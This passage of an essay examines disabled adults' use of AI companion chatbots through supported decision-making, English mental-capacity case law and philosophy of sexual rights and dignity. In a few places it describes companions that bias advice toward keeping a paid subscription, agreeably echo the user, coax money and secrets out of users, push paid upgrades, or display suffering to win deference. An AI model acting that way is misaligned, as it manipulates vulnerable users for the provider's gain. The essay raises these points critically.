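A person's wishes can also conflict. A man may decide at breakfast that he wants to use his AI companion less, then want it back at midnight, and the Committee gives no rule for deciding which wish counts. Its best tool is advance planning, in which the person decides beforehand what should happen and when the plan takes effect. Someone with bipolar disorder could write, while well, that if he spends more than £50 on the app in a week, his sister should freeze his card for seven days. But if he objects when she tries to freeze it, she has to override either his earlier plan or his current wishes.

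The sharpest dispute is over whether anyone may decide for somebody else as a last resort. The Committee wants states to abolish substitute decision-making completely, so offering support alongside it is not enough. It defined a substitute regime by three features: the law removes legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone other than the person can appoint the decision-maker; and decisions follow the person's supposed best interests. The 2014 text joined these with "and", but the corrected text of 2018, which Harding and Taşcıoğlu quote, joins them with "or". Any one feature is therefore enough, and even a narrow power to stop one purchase could count as substitute decision-making.

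Burch rejects the Committee's demand. Barclay argues that for people with lifelong severe or profound cognitive disabilities, surrogate decisions often show more respect than supported ones. It can also be dishonest to call a decision the person's own. If a supporter interprets the gestures of someone who has never used language, and a company takes a payment as a result, the supporter has effectively made the decision, and attributing it to the person makes the supporter harder to hold to account.

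Powers meant as a last resort tend to be used more widely, which supports the Committee's position. Harding and Taşcıoğlu found that frontline staff still defaulted to best-interests decisions, although English law requires them to presume capacity and many had significant training in it. This is a good reason to keep any last-resort power narrow, but it doesn't show that such a power is never needed. With AI companions, the clearest case for one is someone who approves every payment the app proposes and cannot understand that this is why their bank account is empty. Even then, a power to stop the payments need not include a power to end the conversations.

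### Pennsylvania's advice to carers

The Pennsylvania Office of Developmental Programs has guidance on AI companions that may reach some of the many carers who will never read a UN document. It warns of misplaced trust, dependence, weak data security, wrong or stereotyped answers, and possible exposure to information about methods of self-harm. The office also says it wants to expand access to technology that helps people make decisions, and directs readers to nine assistive technology centres around the state.

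Not all of the office's practical suggestions support the person's own decisions. Talking about what a companion can't do does, because it gives the person facts they need. Time limits do too if the person chooses the number of hours, but they become a form of control if the carer chooses. Using the companion together is a sensible way to learn an app, but in a romance it means the carer sits in on intimate conversations, and the Committee requires supporters to respect privacy fully. A carer could demonstrate the app on a separate account instead.

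The guidance has no step for asking what the person wants from the companion, and no advice for when the person and the carer disagree. It mostly helps carers manage people's use of companions, although much of the material would be equally useful for supported decision-making.

### An example: Leanne and Jay

Leanne, who is invented, is 34 and has a mild intellectual disability. She rents a flat and gets a few hours of support a week. After rent, food and travel she has £90 a month to spend, and £30 of it pays for Jay, her chatbot boyfriend. Her mother wants her to cancel. Casey and colleagues describe an Australian training programme, the La Trobe framework, which divides supported decision-making into seven steps. Parents who took the training said it made them more aware of their unconscious influence. For Leanne, the steps might go like this:

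1. Know the person. Leanne chooses her own supporters: Priya, a friend from her self-advocacy group, to talk about Jay, and Tom, her support worker, to help with the money. She doesn't choose her mother and needn't say why. Priya knows that Leanne tends to say yes if someone asks her a question twice, so she asks once and waits.

2. Describe the decision. Her mother's question is whether Leanne should have a chatbot boyfriend at all. Leanne's is whether Jay is worth £30 a month, and that is the one they discuss.

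3. Understand what she wants. Leanne likes having someone ask about her day, and she likes being a girlfriend. She also wants to go to the Friday disco, which costs about £40 a month, and on a seaside weekend in six months' time, which costs £120. To weigh these up, she needs to know that no human being is typing Jay's messages, that the £30 will go out every month until she cancels, and how to cancel. She also needs to know that the company keeps her messages, can change Jay or shut him down, and has built him to be agreeable. Tom lays nine £10 notes on the table and takes three away. Priya makes a new character on a free account and changes its name and job, so that Leanne can watch it turn into somebody else. They leave Jay alone, because doing this to him would upset her. Then Leanne explains it all back in her own words.

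4. Take account of constraints. Jay, the disco and £20 a month towards the weekend would use up the whole £90, with nothing left for clothes or coffee. A yearly subscription would work out at £18 a month, but she would have to find £216 at once and might not get it back if the company changed Jay.

5. Consider whether a formal process is needed. Usually it isn't, unless someone else controls the money. One care manager told Harding and Taşcıoğlu that her company acts as appointee for residents' benefits, which means it receives the money on their behalf. A provider in that position could refuse the £30 without anyone ever discussing Leanne's capacity. Tom therefore gets written confirmation that the £90 is hers to spend.

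6. Reach the decision. Priya says that she would drop Jay and go to the seaside. Leanne keeps Jay and the disco and gives up the weekend. She also decides to pay monthly and to block purchases inside the app, so that Jay can't cost more than £30.

7. Carry it out. Tom helps with the phone settings. If her mother or the housing provider tries to stop the payments, Leanne can ask an advocate for help. The three of them meet again after the second payment and then every three months, or sooner if the price goes up, Jay changes, Leanne misses two discos in a row, or she asks. At each meeting she says whether she is still glad she kept Jay and whether she still wants Priya and Tom to help.

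Priya thinks Leanne has made a poor bargain. Under the outcome approach, that could count against Leanne's right to decide. But Leanne understands what she is giving up, and plenty of people spend a third of their spare money on something their friends think is silly. Leanne's mother can still object, since the Committee wants third parties to be able to challenge a supporter who isn't following the person's wishes, but she cannot use the reviews to keep asking until Leanne changes her answer.

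The case would be harder if, after several explanations, Leanne still believed that Jay was moving in with her in June and wanted to give up her flat to find a bigger one. Priya and Tom should then keep explaining and try to delay her notice on the flat, since she might not be able to withdraw it. They would have no new reason to stop her from talking to Jay. If no explanation worked and she insisted on giving notice, the Committee and its critics would disagree about what to do next.

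### Could the chatbot be the supporter?

Leanne might also ask Jay for advice. He is available all night, can repeat an explanation as often as she needs and can put a contract into short sentences. Many people have no friend like Priya, and the Committee says states must help create support for isolated people at little or no cost to them. A machine even seems to suit the mental prosthesis account, since it has no distaste for AI romance and no family quarrel of its own.

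But Jay is a bad adviser on whether Leanne should keep him. The company earns £30 a month for as long as she stays, and she would have trouble noticing if it biased his answers towards staying. Even if it didn't, an agreeable model may repeat whichever wish she typed last.

A general assistant from a company with no stake in the subscription would avoid this conflict of interest. It could explain how to cancel, check the arithmetic or help Leanne prepare questions for Tom. This resembles the accessible information the Committee already counts as support. But the assistant would not be a supporter in McCarthy and Howard's sense, because their supporter has to defend an interpretation of the person's outlook to others. An assistant can generate a justification, but nobody can hold it responsible for a bad one. It would also be unlikely to notice that Leanne had stopped coming on Fridays.

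### Choosing to rely on someone

Leanne can accept help, and keep Jay, and still be autonomous. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analysed 90 papers on assistive technology and disabled people's social lives. It found that researchers tended to equate autonomy with managing alone, while many disabled people also valued interdependence. Some wheelchair users, for example, would rather have a carer do a task than use a device that isn't worth the effort.

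Jang and colleagues propose a different goal, "relational sovereignty", a disabled person's authority to decide when to be independent, when to rely on others, and on what terms. They classify experiences on two scales, one from independence to interdependence and the other for how far others recognise the person's authority. Someone left to cope alone against their will scores high on independence and low on sovereignty. Leanne, who chose Priya and can dismiss her, relies on another person but keeps her authority.

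They also define dependence as living under terms that other people impose. Leanne's use of Jay may do her no harm at all, but in this sense she still depends on the company, which alone sets his price and decides how long he stays available. If her mother locked the phone, she would also be imposing terms on Leanne.

The papers analysed were about assistive technology, so applying the idea to an AI partner is an extension, but it does identify a problem that supported decision-making cannot fix. Priya and Tom can help Leanne choose among the terms on offer, but they can't change those terms. The company could switch Jay off overnight, even if Leanne had decided to keep him at every review for years.

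## What have courts decided about online and intimate life?

Priya and Tom cannot stop a company from switching Jay off, but a court can sometimes stop a relative or carer from doing it. A court may also have to decide whether the choice was Leanne's to make. In England and Wales, the Court of Protection decides whether people have the mental capacity to make particular decisions and what should happen if they don't. Its judgments on sex, marriage and internet use are unusually detailed. A limited search found no judgment on AI companions, but the court does not publish every decision, so one may exist. Anyone arguing over Jay would therefore have to reason from cases on other subjects.

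### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

The court applies the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Lord Stephens (2021), in *A Local Authority v JB*, set out its five principles for the UK Supreme Court:

- A person has capacity unless someone proves otherwise, on the balance of probabilities.
- Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable help has failed.
- An unwise decision is not enough to show a lack of capacity.
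- Anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests.
- Before acting, they must consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well.

People lack capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Each decision needs its own assessment. Assessors may explain things in simple language or with pictures, and the person need only remember the explanation for a short time. Stephens defends the right to make unwise decisions partly by arguing that people learn from their mistakes and become more independent, which is very close to Perske's argument.

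Much depends on what counts as relevant information. The longer and subtler the list, the more people will fail.

### Internet use as a separate decision

In February 2019 Mr Justice Cobb decided two linked cases, *Re A* and *Re B*, about people with learning disabilities who used social media. He treated the decision to go online as separate from decisions about care or contact with other people. Otherwise, someone who needed others to arrange their care might also lose control of their phone, which Cobb thought would take away autonomy in an area very important to disabled people. He referred to the UN disability convention on this point, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Re A* (2019).

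Cobb then listed what a person must be able to understand. As set out in Mental Health Law Online's *Re A*, the list covers six matters:

1. Other people may pass on what you share, and you may be unable to stop them.
2. Some sites have settings that limit who can see it.
3. Rude or offensive material may upset people.
4. Strangers may lie about who they are.
5. Some of them may exploit or hurt you.
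6. Extremely offensive material may be illegal and get you into trouble with the police.

A person has to know that privacy settings exist, but not how they work. Cobb also heard argument about requiring people to understand the risk of psychological harm, including compulsive use, and decided against it. Many users with capacity never consider that risk or don't care about it, so he would not require disabled users to weigh it.

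Cobb found that A lacked capacity under this test and approved a plan to keep him safe online. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Re A*, he made only an interim declaration about B, so that she could first have help to gain capacity. In its headline on the rulings, The Times said that social workers could stop "vulnerable people" from using social media. The Transparency Project, a legal education charity, pointed out that the court can decide only for adults who lack capacity, and that many vulnerable adults have it.

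In *Re AA*, Mr Justice Keehan (2021) decided the case of AA, a vulnerable 20-year-old autistic man who had endangered his life through a sexual practice and sent a naked photograph to someone he met online. AA blocked this person when he asked for more explicit pictures. A psychiatrist thought AA lacked capacity because he could not apply what he learned about one danger to another. Keehan disagreed because there was no evidence that AA had put himself at risk online in many months. AA's social worker said he had "blossomed" after staff relaxed other restrictions.

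Keehan added that even if AA did lack capacity, staff should stop checking his devices daily, because the checks revealed very little and upset him. A carer who reads someone's conversations with an AI partner every evening would face the same objection, unless this protected the person.

Evidence of continuing harm led to a different result for Tony, a deaf man in his fifties who had repeatedly looked at images of child sexual abuse. *TW v Middlesbrough Council* (Gollop, 2023) describes how he attended schools for hearing children, where he had little chance to communicate with his peers. A psychologist fluent in British Sign Language found that his IQ was too high for a diagnosis of learning disability. He had learned to say that the images were wrong, but he didn't understand how they harmed children or what prison would be like. Both sides agreed that he lacked capacity to make decisions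 about his internet use, a finding that doesn't require a formal diagnosis, and Gollop, sitting as a deputy judge, agreed.

Tony's case suggests that a stock answer is weak evidence that the user of an AI companion understands what it is. A man may repeat "it's only a computer" because he has noticed that staff like to hear it. An assessor would learn more by asking him what would happen if he invited his companion to dinner.

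### Can a family switch it off?

XY is a 29-year-old autistic man whose parents and brothers were his welfare deputies, meaning the court had authorised them to make certain personal decisions for him. Their order covered "particular leisure or social activities", and they argued that this included his internet use. They had reason to want control, because XY had given strangers his name and address online, and in 2024 a mental health worker had lifted every restriction on his devices without consulting the family.

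In *Re XY*, Judge Hilder (2026) ruled against the family. Welfare deputies have only the powers the court expressly gives them, and after *Re A* a power over social activities does not extend to the internet. She also refused to add a power over internet use, because the family and the public bodies had by then agreed on a plan. On this reasoning, a daughter with authority over her father's social activities could not use that authority to delete his AI companion.

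However, the ruling offers limited protection, because most decisions for adults without capacity never involve a deputy or a judge. The Act protects carers from liability if they take reasonable steps to check the person's capacity, and reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that they are acting in the person's best interests. A court would review the daughter's actions only if someone challenged them.

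Families may also find it easier to become deputies. Sir Stephen Cobb (2026), by now president of the court, held in the Court of Appeal in *Re HB* that the parents of a 22-year-old man who does not speak should be his welfare deputies. Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal clarifies test for personal welfare deputyship in Re HB* reports his view that this could help the man take part in decisions, because his parents understood his wishes. Cobb agreed with Hilder that the court can still make a decision itself, even when a deputy is willing to make it.

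Control of money may matter more in practice. In 2025 the Office of the Public Guardian, which supervises deputies, received 174 orders about personal welfare and more than 12,500 about property and finances. Financial deputies commonly have a general authority, so one could end access to a paid companion by not renewing the subscription.

### Sex and marriage

JB, a 38-year-old autistic man, badly wanted a sexual partner but did not understand that a woman could change her mind during sex. The Supreme Court had to decide whether this was relevant to his capacity to decide to have sex. Stephens held that it was, because a person making that decision must understand that the other person must be able to consent and must consent throughout. The other relevant information covers the nature of the act, one's own right to refuse, pregnancy and infection. The court sent the case back for a final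 decision about JB's capacity.

Stephens also tried to limit the test, saying it must not require people to foresee more consequences than others do, or to analyse a choice in more detail. In a 2025 case this principle helped W, a 32-year-old woman with a learning disability who worked at McDonald's. She had been through a forced marriage that involved rape, and in 2016 a judge found that she lacked capacity for sex and marriage. A nurse later taught her about relationships. By 2025 a psychiatrist thought she could make these decisions but would struggle to refuse someone she wanted to please. She had, for example, shoplifted for a friend although she knew it was wrong. Her social worker thought this difficulty meant she still lacked capacity.

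In *Re W*, Judge Farquhar (2025) found that a woman had the capacity, with support, to have sex and to marry, although everyone agreed that she lacked the capacity to make decisions about contact with others. The judge reasoned that her carers could help her judge whether a new boyfriend was safe. If she slept with someone before they could help, she would be doing what many people do, since few adults assess whether a new partner respects them. Farquhar quoted another judge's warning that "paternalism has no place" in this work.

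W's difficulty could also arise with an app, since someone who can't refuse a friend may not be able to refuse a chatbot that keeps suggesting a paid upgrade. If Farquhar's approach applies, the person should get support, such as a block on purchases, and keep the AI companion.

Marriage cases support the same conclusion. The September issue of 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) covers a ruling by Mr Justice Hayden about a 20-year-old woman who had married in Pakistan. He observed that some couples negotiate prenuptial agreements while others know nothing about the law. A person must understand that marriage is a formal, lasting agreement that changes their status, but need not understand whether its terms are fair. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection considers correct legal test*, another judge held in 2025 that once someone understands what marriage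 is, the court should not evaluate the person they have chosen. By analogy, a judge who was satisfied that Leanne knew what an AI companion was should not ask whether Jay was good enough for her.

### What changes when the partner is a program

Much of the relevant information in *JB* does not apply to a chatbot. No second human has to consent, and nobody can become pregnant or catch an infection, so JB's misunderstanding would not in itself prevent him from having an AI girlfriend. A court might still ask whether a companion that never refuses was making him more dangerous to women, because Stephens counts foreseeable harm to other people as relevant information. The court would need evidence about JB himself, not just a general suspicion of chatbots.

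The Mental Capacity Act forbids anyone to consent to sex on another person's behalf, so someone who lacks the capacity to decide about sex loses all sexual relationships. That rule probably doesn't cover erotic conversation with a program, though no court seems to have decided the point. If it doesn't, carers or a judge could decide that keeping the AI companion is in the person's best interests.

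A relationship with an AI companion also lacks one protection that a relationship with a human girlfriend has. A deputy has no power to prohibit a person from having contact with someone in the deputy's care, but Jay isn't a person, so this rule doesn't apply.

### A draft list of relevant information

A list for AI companions, modelled on the one in *Re A*, might contain four points, most of which Priya and Tom went through with Leanne:

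1. The companion is a computer program. No person is writing its messages, and it can't come and live with you.
2. The company may keep what you write or send, and people you don't know may see it.
3. It may cost money, and the payments may continue until you cancel them.
4. The company can change the companion or close it down, even if you don't want it to.

Stephens accepts that relevant information varies with the facts, so the details would depend on the app. The third point, for example, would not apply if the companion were free.

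The first point matters most, but it should not become a test of technical knowledge. Just as A didn't have to know how privacy settings worked, Leanne doesn't have to know what a language model is. She also shouldn't fail for thinking that Jay is fond of her. Many users with capacity believe that their companions miss them, and requiring her to know better would hold her to a higher standard than theirs.

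The fourth point, that a companion might vanish, is harder to justify. Many capable users have apparently never considered it, and Cobb left psychological harm off his list for a similar reason. But the point is easy to explain, and the loss can be severe. It probably belongs in the test only where losing the companion would endanger the person, and everyone else should be told about it as advice.

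Dependence is missing from the list for Cobb's reason, but it may still matter in an individual case. Eight months after *Re A*, a psychologist assessed whether XY had capacity to decide on his screen time, because the hours he spent on his device were endangering his health. Under the Act's code of practice, understanding also matters more when a decision could have grave consequences. If a woman stopped eating and sleeping the last time she used a companion, she should be able to understand that this could happen again.

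### If the person lacks capacity

A finding that someone lacks capacity does not settle what should happen next. In *Re MM* (2007), which concerned a woman whose local authority wanted to control her contact with her long-term partner, Mr Justice Munby asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?" He accepted that some risks are too great, but he wanted authorities to weigh the happiness a person would lose against the safety they would gain. Authorities deciding whether to remove someone's AI partner would have to do the same.

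Less restrictive options include a free account, a spending limit or a fixed bedtime for the phone. Some options are less restrictive only in theory. When staff told Tony that he could use a computer under supervision, he said he would rather not use one at all. Supervision was strongly justified in his case because his internet use involved serious crimes against children. But for an ordinary romance with a chatbot, having staff read the conversations could amount to a ban.

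The Supreme Court has recently given more legal weight to the wishes of people who lack capacity. The June issue of 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) describes a ruling that people who cannot make decisions about their home and care may still give consent that counts when a court decides whether they have been deprived of their liberty. This takes their feelings seriously, but the warning from Meng and colleagues still applies, because a resident who doesn't protest when staff remove her companion may not have accepted the loss.

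### Is the test itself discriminatory?

The UN committee on disability rights rejects all functional tests of capacity, and JB's lawyers brought a version of its objection to the Supreme Court. They argued that the rule discriminated against JB by asking him to analyse consent when most people decide about sex by instinct, and that it created a separate standard for disabled people, contrary to Article 12. Stephens replied that the standard was the same for all, because everybody who has sex must think about whether the other person consents. He also declined to examine whether the UK had breached a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v JB* argues that expecting JB to understand the need for consent is not discriminatory if anyone should be able to understand it.

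This answer is good on what JB had to understand but weaker on why only people with an impairment have to take the test. A man with no impairment may share all of JB's beliefs about consent. Criminal courts can punish him if he assaults someone, but the Court of Protection cannot find that he lacks capacity. Protecting potential victims is a strong reason to accept that inequality in sexual cases. That reason is mostly absent when someone wants an AI companion, since the money, privacy and feelings at risk are usually the user's own. Because most adults can subscribe without understanding any of the four points on the draft list, keeping the list short makes the test less unfair to disabled people but does not make it equal.

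In the courts' defence, AA and W also won under the functional test. In each case a professional argued that they could not decide, and because the law presumes capacity, the professional's side had to prove it. If the test were abolished, carers could still take phones away, and the people they care for might have no clear legal standard for challenging them. But it took W a long time to win. She went through eight capacity assessments between 2016 and 2025, and she told her solicitor that having sex was her right and that "this has been going on too long".

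## Do disabled people have a claim to intimacy that a chatbot could meet?

When W told her solicitor that having sex was her right, she wanted the authorities to stop preventing her from having it. She wasn't asking anyone to find her a boyfriend. People can easily confuse these two demands and then mistake a good objection to the second for an objection to the first.

Romance raises the stakes for both autonomy and protection. Deleting a chatbot that helps with recipes takes away a convenience, but a carer who deletes a disabled person's romantic partner, even an artificial one, is interfering in that person's intimate life, which many disabled people have good reason to find familiar.

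### A history of protective denial

Through much of the 20th century, authorities in many parts of the world forcibly sterilised people with intellectual disabilities and confined them in institutions that kept men and women apart. The purpose was eugenic, to protect the population rather than the person. McCarthy, Bates and colleagues (2021) recall this history in *Love makes me feel good inside and my heart is fixed*, and add that many of these people managed to have relationships anyway. Clough and Pritchard-Jones (2025), in *Introduction*, describe a legal framework that classed people with cognitive disabilities as "defectives" in need of confinement. The law has since changed, but they say professional practice is arguably still very risk-averse.

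Today's carers usually do mean to protect the disabled person, but an old assumption that disabled people have no love life to lose makes the protection seem harmless. *A Critical Review of Sexuality, Technology and Disability* (2025) notes a long habit of portraying them as asexual. According to Pasciuto, Cava and Falzone (2023), in *The Potential Use of Sex Robots in Adults with Autistic Spectrum Disorders*, many people still think of those with intellectual disabilities as children who need constant supervision. Old age makes the problem worse, as Jecker (2020) argues in *Pride or shame*, because others see an older disabled person as a possible victim of sexual abuse, and as too old for sex in any case. Anyone who believes this will think that a client loses nothing when the romantic features are removed from their app.

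### What people say about love

McCarthy and colleagues interviewed 40 adults with intellectual disabilities in the UK, aged 22 to 71, of whom 23 had a partner. Most said that a loving relationship was very important to them. The interviews mostly contradicted the belief of some relatives and staff in linked studies that people with intellectual disabilities had a "Disney" view of romance. One interviewee remarked that people dress up for the first date and are in leggings by the third month. Another described an abusive husband who had cheated on her while she was pregnant.

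Many of the obstacles they faced were mundane. A cinema ticket cost £12, and staff finished their shifts before evening events ended. One person, who shared a house with five others, could see her boyfriend only if enough staff were on duty. Another had to clear a night away with staff, who would carry out a safeguarding check. Several complained that carers watched them too closely or made decisions about relationships for them. One said, "Let me make my own mistakes," which expresses the principle known as the dignity of risk.

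An AI companion would get round some of these obstacles, as it might for Colin, who had lost his evening support. One interviewee had failed at speed dating because "it takes me about half an hour to get my words out", but a conversation with a chatbot has no such time limit. Still, a chatbot can't supply much of what the interviewees valued, such as hugs, growing old with someone, or looking after a girlfriend when she was ill. One woman had felt excluded because, unlike other women, she wasn't living with a partner or having babies. An AI boyfriend would not have made her feel more like them, and might have embarrassed her further.

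These were volunteers, so they probably cared more about relationships than most, and the interviews left out people with severe or profound disabilities. The interviews also concerned human partners, and the evidence on AI partners is thinner. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), eight of 13 people with AI companions mentioned, without being asked, that they were autistic or had ADHD, and said this was a key reason the relationship worked for them. One participant saw the companion as filling a different role from a human spouse. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot*, an analysis of YouTube comments, found neurodivergent commenters who linked their AI relationships to a lifetime of exclusion and defended them as better than the alternatives they had. The study could not check their accounts, but it does show that some of the people whom restrictions aim to protect would argue against those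 restrictions.

### Three claims

A "right to intimacy" could mean any of three things:

1. A liberty: nobody may stop Leanne from having Jay, or from having a human boyfriend.
2. A claim to support: somebody has to help her, for instance with sex education, with transport to the disco, or with the settings on Jay's app.
3. A claim to provision: somebody has to supply her with a partner, or with a substitute for one.

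In *A Defence of Sexual Inclusion*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that many people need sexual experience for a full life, so it is a good that a society can distribute fairly or unfairly, like meaningful work. People whom society has unjustly excluded may then have a set of related rights, just as the right to a fair trial is made up of several rights. The set could include an end to some legal bans, better training for carers, and sex aids for those who can't afford them. It does not include a right to sex with another person, which Danaher calls "morally abhorrent".

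Di Nucci (2017), in *Sexual Rights, Disability and Sex Robots*, describes a conflict between a right to sexual satisfaction and the freedom to refuse sex. Some people cannot satisfy their sexual needs without help, so if they have a right to satisfaction, somebody must have a duty to provide it. But if everyone is free to refuse sex, nobody can have that duty. Di Nucci would put the freedom to refuse first.

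A claim to a substitute avoids the dilemma, because a machine has no freedom to lose, but needing one may not create a right to it. Di Nucci gives the example of a man who sells his car to help a neighbour who has lost her job. Her need matters morally, but she had no right to the money, and the same might be true of sexual needs. Whether the state should pay is a further question. In *Sexual Rights and Disability* (2011), Di Nucci rejected Jacob Appel's proposal that the state pay for severely disabled people's sexual pleasure, and instead suggested charities whose members would volunteer to provide it.

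None of this is an objection to the first claim, because Leanne's freedom to keep Jay doesn't oblige anyone to give her physical intimacy, and she pays for him herself. She also doesn't have to show that romance is important enough to be a right, since adults don't have to show that about their hobbies. Earp and Grunt-Mejer, in *Robots and sexual ethics*, similarly separate the question of whether the state should provide robots from whether it should prohibit them.

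Feminist critics worry that talk of sexual exclusion encourages men to think that women owe them sex. Danaher replies that the bundle doesn't include access to anyone's body, but concedes that this reply is too quick. The philosopher Kate Manne argues that patriarchal societies also expect women to give men care, admiration and attention, which are what girlfriend apps sell. If such apps taught men to demand the same from women, the case for restricting them would rest on harm to others, which Mill accepted as a reason for restriction. That case would need evidence, and it would apply to every man who uses such an app, disabled or not.

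The second claim has some legal backing in England. McCarthy and colleagues point out that the Care Act 2014 recognises reducing isolation as a need that can qualify for support. Their interviewees mainly wanted help meeting people. Some praised specialist dating agencies, whose staff had sat a few tables away during a first date. The agencies had many more male members than female, so a heterosexual man could wait a long time. An AI companion might keep him company while he waits, but it would not fulfil a council's duty to help him meet someone.

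### From sex robots to text companions

Philosophers argued about substitutes with bodies before they argued about chatbots, and some of their reasoning carries over better than the rest.

Di Nucci proposes sex robots as the practical solution to the dilemma. The robots would have to be advanced enough for care staff to monitor them without taking part, but not so advanced that they had sexual rights themselves. Di Nucci also treats users' vulnerability as a reason to favour robots, because designers can program a robot not to abuse anyone, which nobody can do with a human carer.

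A text companion also avoids the dilemma, but it is little use to the people Di Nucci has in mind, who are too severely disabled to satisfy themselves physically and in some cases too impaired to follow a conversation. Di Nucci expressly means sexual care, not psychological support, and Jay mostly gives Leanne support. The safety argument is also weaker, because although Jay can't assault Leanne, it could coax money and secrets out of her, and the closer monitoring that makes a robot safer would mean staff reading her intimate messages. Di Nucci would hold health officials responsible for foreseeable faults in the robots they deploy, but Leanne downloaded Jay herself, so no official would be responsible for its faults.

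Jecker's argument applies better to companions because it concerns much more than physical pleasure. Jecker argues that sex helps people tell the story of their lives, express emotion, bond with others and make plans, and that society should support these capabilities up to a decent minimum as part of respecting dignity. For older adults with disabilities, that could include access to well-designed robots. Jecker responds to the complaint that such relationships rest on a lie by saying that people can enjoy a robot as a robot, and that some older people may care less about truth than about having something to look forward to. Critics should also consider the person's real options, since for some the alternative is celibacy.

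Four commentators replied, and Earp and Grunt-Mejer report the main exchanges. Robert Sparrow called sex with a robot high-tech masturbation. His *Sex robot fantasies* (2021) accepts Jecker's account of why sex matters but argues that the claims about what robots can do are exaggerated. Tom Sorell argued that real affiliation requires two wills, and that a partner who is always willing has given theirs up, so one person decides everything. Alexander Boni-Saenz doubted that many people would find robots adequate but thought a few might in old age.

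Language models have since made long, responsive conversation widely available, which answers some of the doubts about what machines can do, but not those about bodies. Sorell's point applies fully to companions, since Jay never has a bad day that matters and Leanne can't do him any good. But Sorell shows only that Jay is a poor substitute for a boyfriend. Jay can still be worth having as someone to tell about her day, and Leanne may know that he offers nothing more.

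Earp and Grunt-Mejer raise a dilemma about Jecker's reply to critics who say that using a sex robot amounts to rehearsing rape, because the robot cannot consent. Jecker replies that the robot is only a toy. But the more toy-like it is, the less it can support the capability to bond with others, and the reply weakens as the robot comes to feel like a partner. The consent objection is less pressing for most AI companions, because chatting about the day simulates no assault, although some erotic role-play does. The doubt about whether a toy can support bonding applies equally to companions.

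The objection with the most practical weight is that substitutes could weaken efforts to include disabled people. Carnemolla (2018), in *Sex, technology and disability*, quotes David, a young man with cerebral palsy who wants a husband, two children and his own restaurant. He can't get his wheelchair into many clubs and cafés, so he has trouble meeting anyone. Carnemolla warns that treating robots as the remedy could deepen disabled people's exclusion. The danger is greater with text companions because a subscription costs far less than a ramp or a support worker's evenings, which gives a council short of money a reason to choose the subscription.

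This also shows a weakness in Jecker's question about real options. David's options are poor partly because other people built steps, and treating those options as fixed excuses those people. But removing an app from David's phone would not get any ramps built. The objection is a good reason to stop a council or care provider from counting an AI companion as a substitute for help with human relationships, but not a reason for them to stop David from using one while he waits, or because he likes it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) gives part of the responsibility to designers, who should make companions that encourage time with friends and family and respond well when a user mentions another relationship.

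### Does an AI partner offend the user's self-respect?

Jecker thinks that dignity supports giving people access to artificial partners. van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, think that dignity counts against using them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes dignity as a "debate stopper", since people invoke it to rule certain justifications out altogether, so it is worth setting out what van der Rijt and colleagues actually mean by it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

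1. Dignity is a person's standing among moral agents, who can make demands of one another and owe each other's demands a serious answer. If a man is standing on your foot, you needn't appeal to his kindness. You can simply tell him to move.
2. This recognition must be mutual. A person who grants such authority to something that cannot grant it in return submits to it.
3. People owe respect to themselves as well as to others, so they have a duty not to lower themselves in this way.
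4. Current chatbots have no moral attitudes and can't recognise anyone's standing.
5. The whole point of a companion is to treat it as if it were a friend or a lover who could.
6. So using one violates the user's self-respect.

Van der Rijt and colleagues illustrate step 2 with the legend that Caligula wanted to make his horse a consul. Senators who had to heed the horse's "advice" would have been humiliated, because the horse could never treat them as equals in return. Thanking a toaster, by contrast, is harmless play. They accept that companions may relieve loneliness, but argue that putting one's interests before one's dignity is a typical failure of self-respect. Even good evidence of benefit therefore doesn't rebut their argument.

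Step 5 is open to challenge, because users often know what they are talking to. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that users remained aware that the chatbot was artificial, even when they had deep feelings for it. Van der Rijt and colleagues anticipate this objection and grant that many users are consciously pretending, but they think even experienced users sometimes forget they are pretending. Some evidence supports their view. *Digital Companionship* also found that some Replika users came to feel morally responsible for their companions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community whose rules forbid discussing whether AI is sentient, found members describing a companion as though it had to choose between competing identities.

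Even a user who slips isn't necessarily submitting to anything. Leanne can say goodnight to Jay, and half believe he hears it, without giving him any authority over her. Asking his permission to go to the disco would give him that authority. Van der Rijt and colleagues' examples of self-debasement include a person who sacrifices a career to a partner's exotic household demands and an owner who stops saving for retirement to buy luxuries for a pet. Leanne gave up a seaside weekend to keep Jay, which sounds similar, but she did it because she enjoys him. The argument would have some force if she had done it to spare his feelings.

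Step 2 also has an awkward consequence. Babies, and some people with profound cognitive disabilities, cannot recognise anyone's moral authority either, yet a father who apologises to his baby for being late with her bottle hasn't lowered himself. Van der Rijt and colleagues could answer that he is caring for her, not submitting to her judgement. That seems right, but it implies that affection and courtesy towards something that can't reciprocate are not in themselves submission, and they make up most of what people do with AI companions. The baby can suffer and, on the dominant view, a current chatbot can't. That difference makes the user's tenderness misplaced, perhaps even a little foolish, but not obviously degrading.

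Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty that Leanne owes to herself, and such a duty doesn't by itself entitle anyone else to enforce it. Few people would want a court to order the servile spouse back to work. Leanne's friends may still tell her that she is undervaluing herself. But on van der Rijt and colleagues' own account, dismissing people's complaints as unworthy of a reply offends their dignity, so a mother who deleted Jay for the sake of Leanne's dignity and dismissed her protests that way would herself offend it. The argument also applies equally to every user, disabled or not.

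Van der Rijt and colleagues conclude that companies should not design chatbots to imitate human agents, and that chatbots should not replace people in practices that depend on mutual recognition. They don't call for carers to take chatbots away from users. Both conclusions are more persuasive than the claim that each user debases herself. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) likewise recommends that designers not push users into treating a chatbot as a real moral partner. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that companions avoid displays of fear or suffering that make users protective, unless these do some clear good. If Jay begged Leanne not to go out on Friday, that would be a request for the deference that van der Rijt and colleagues object to.

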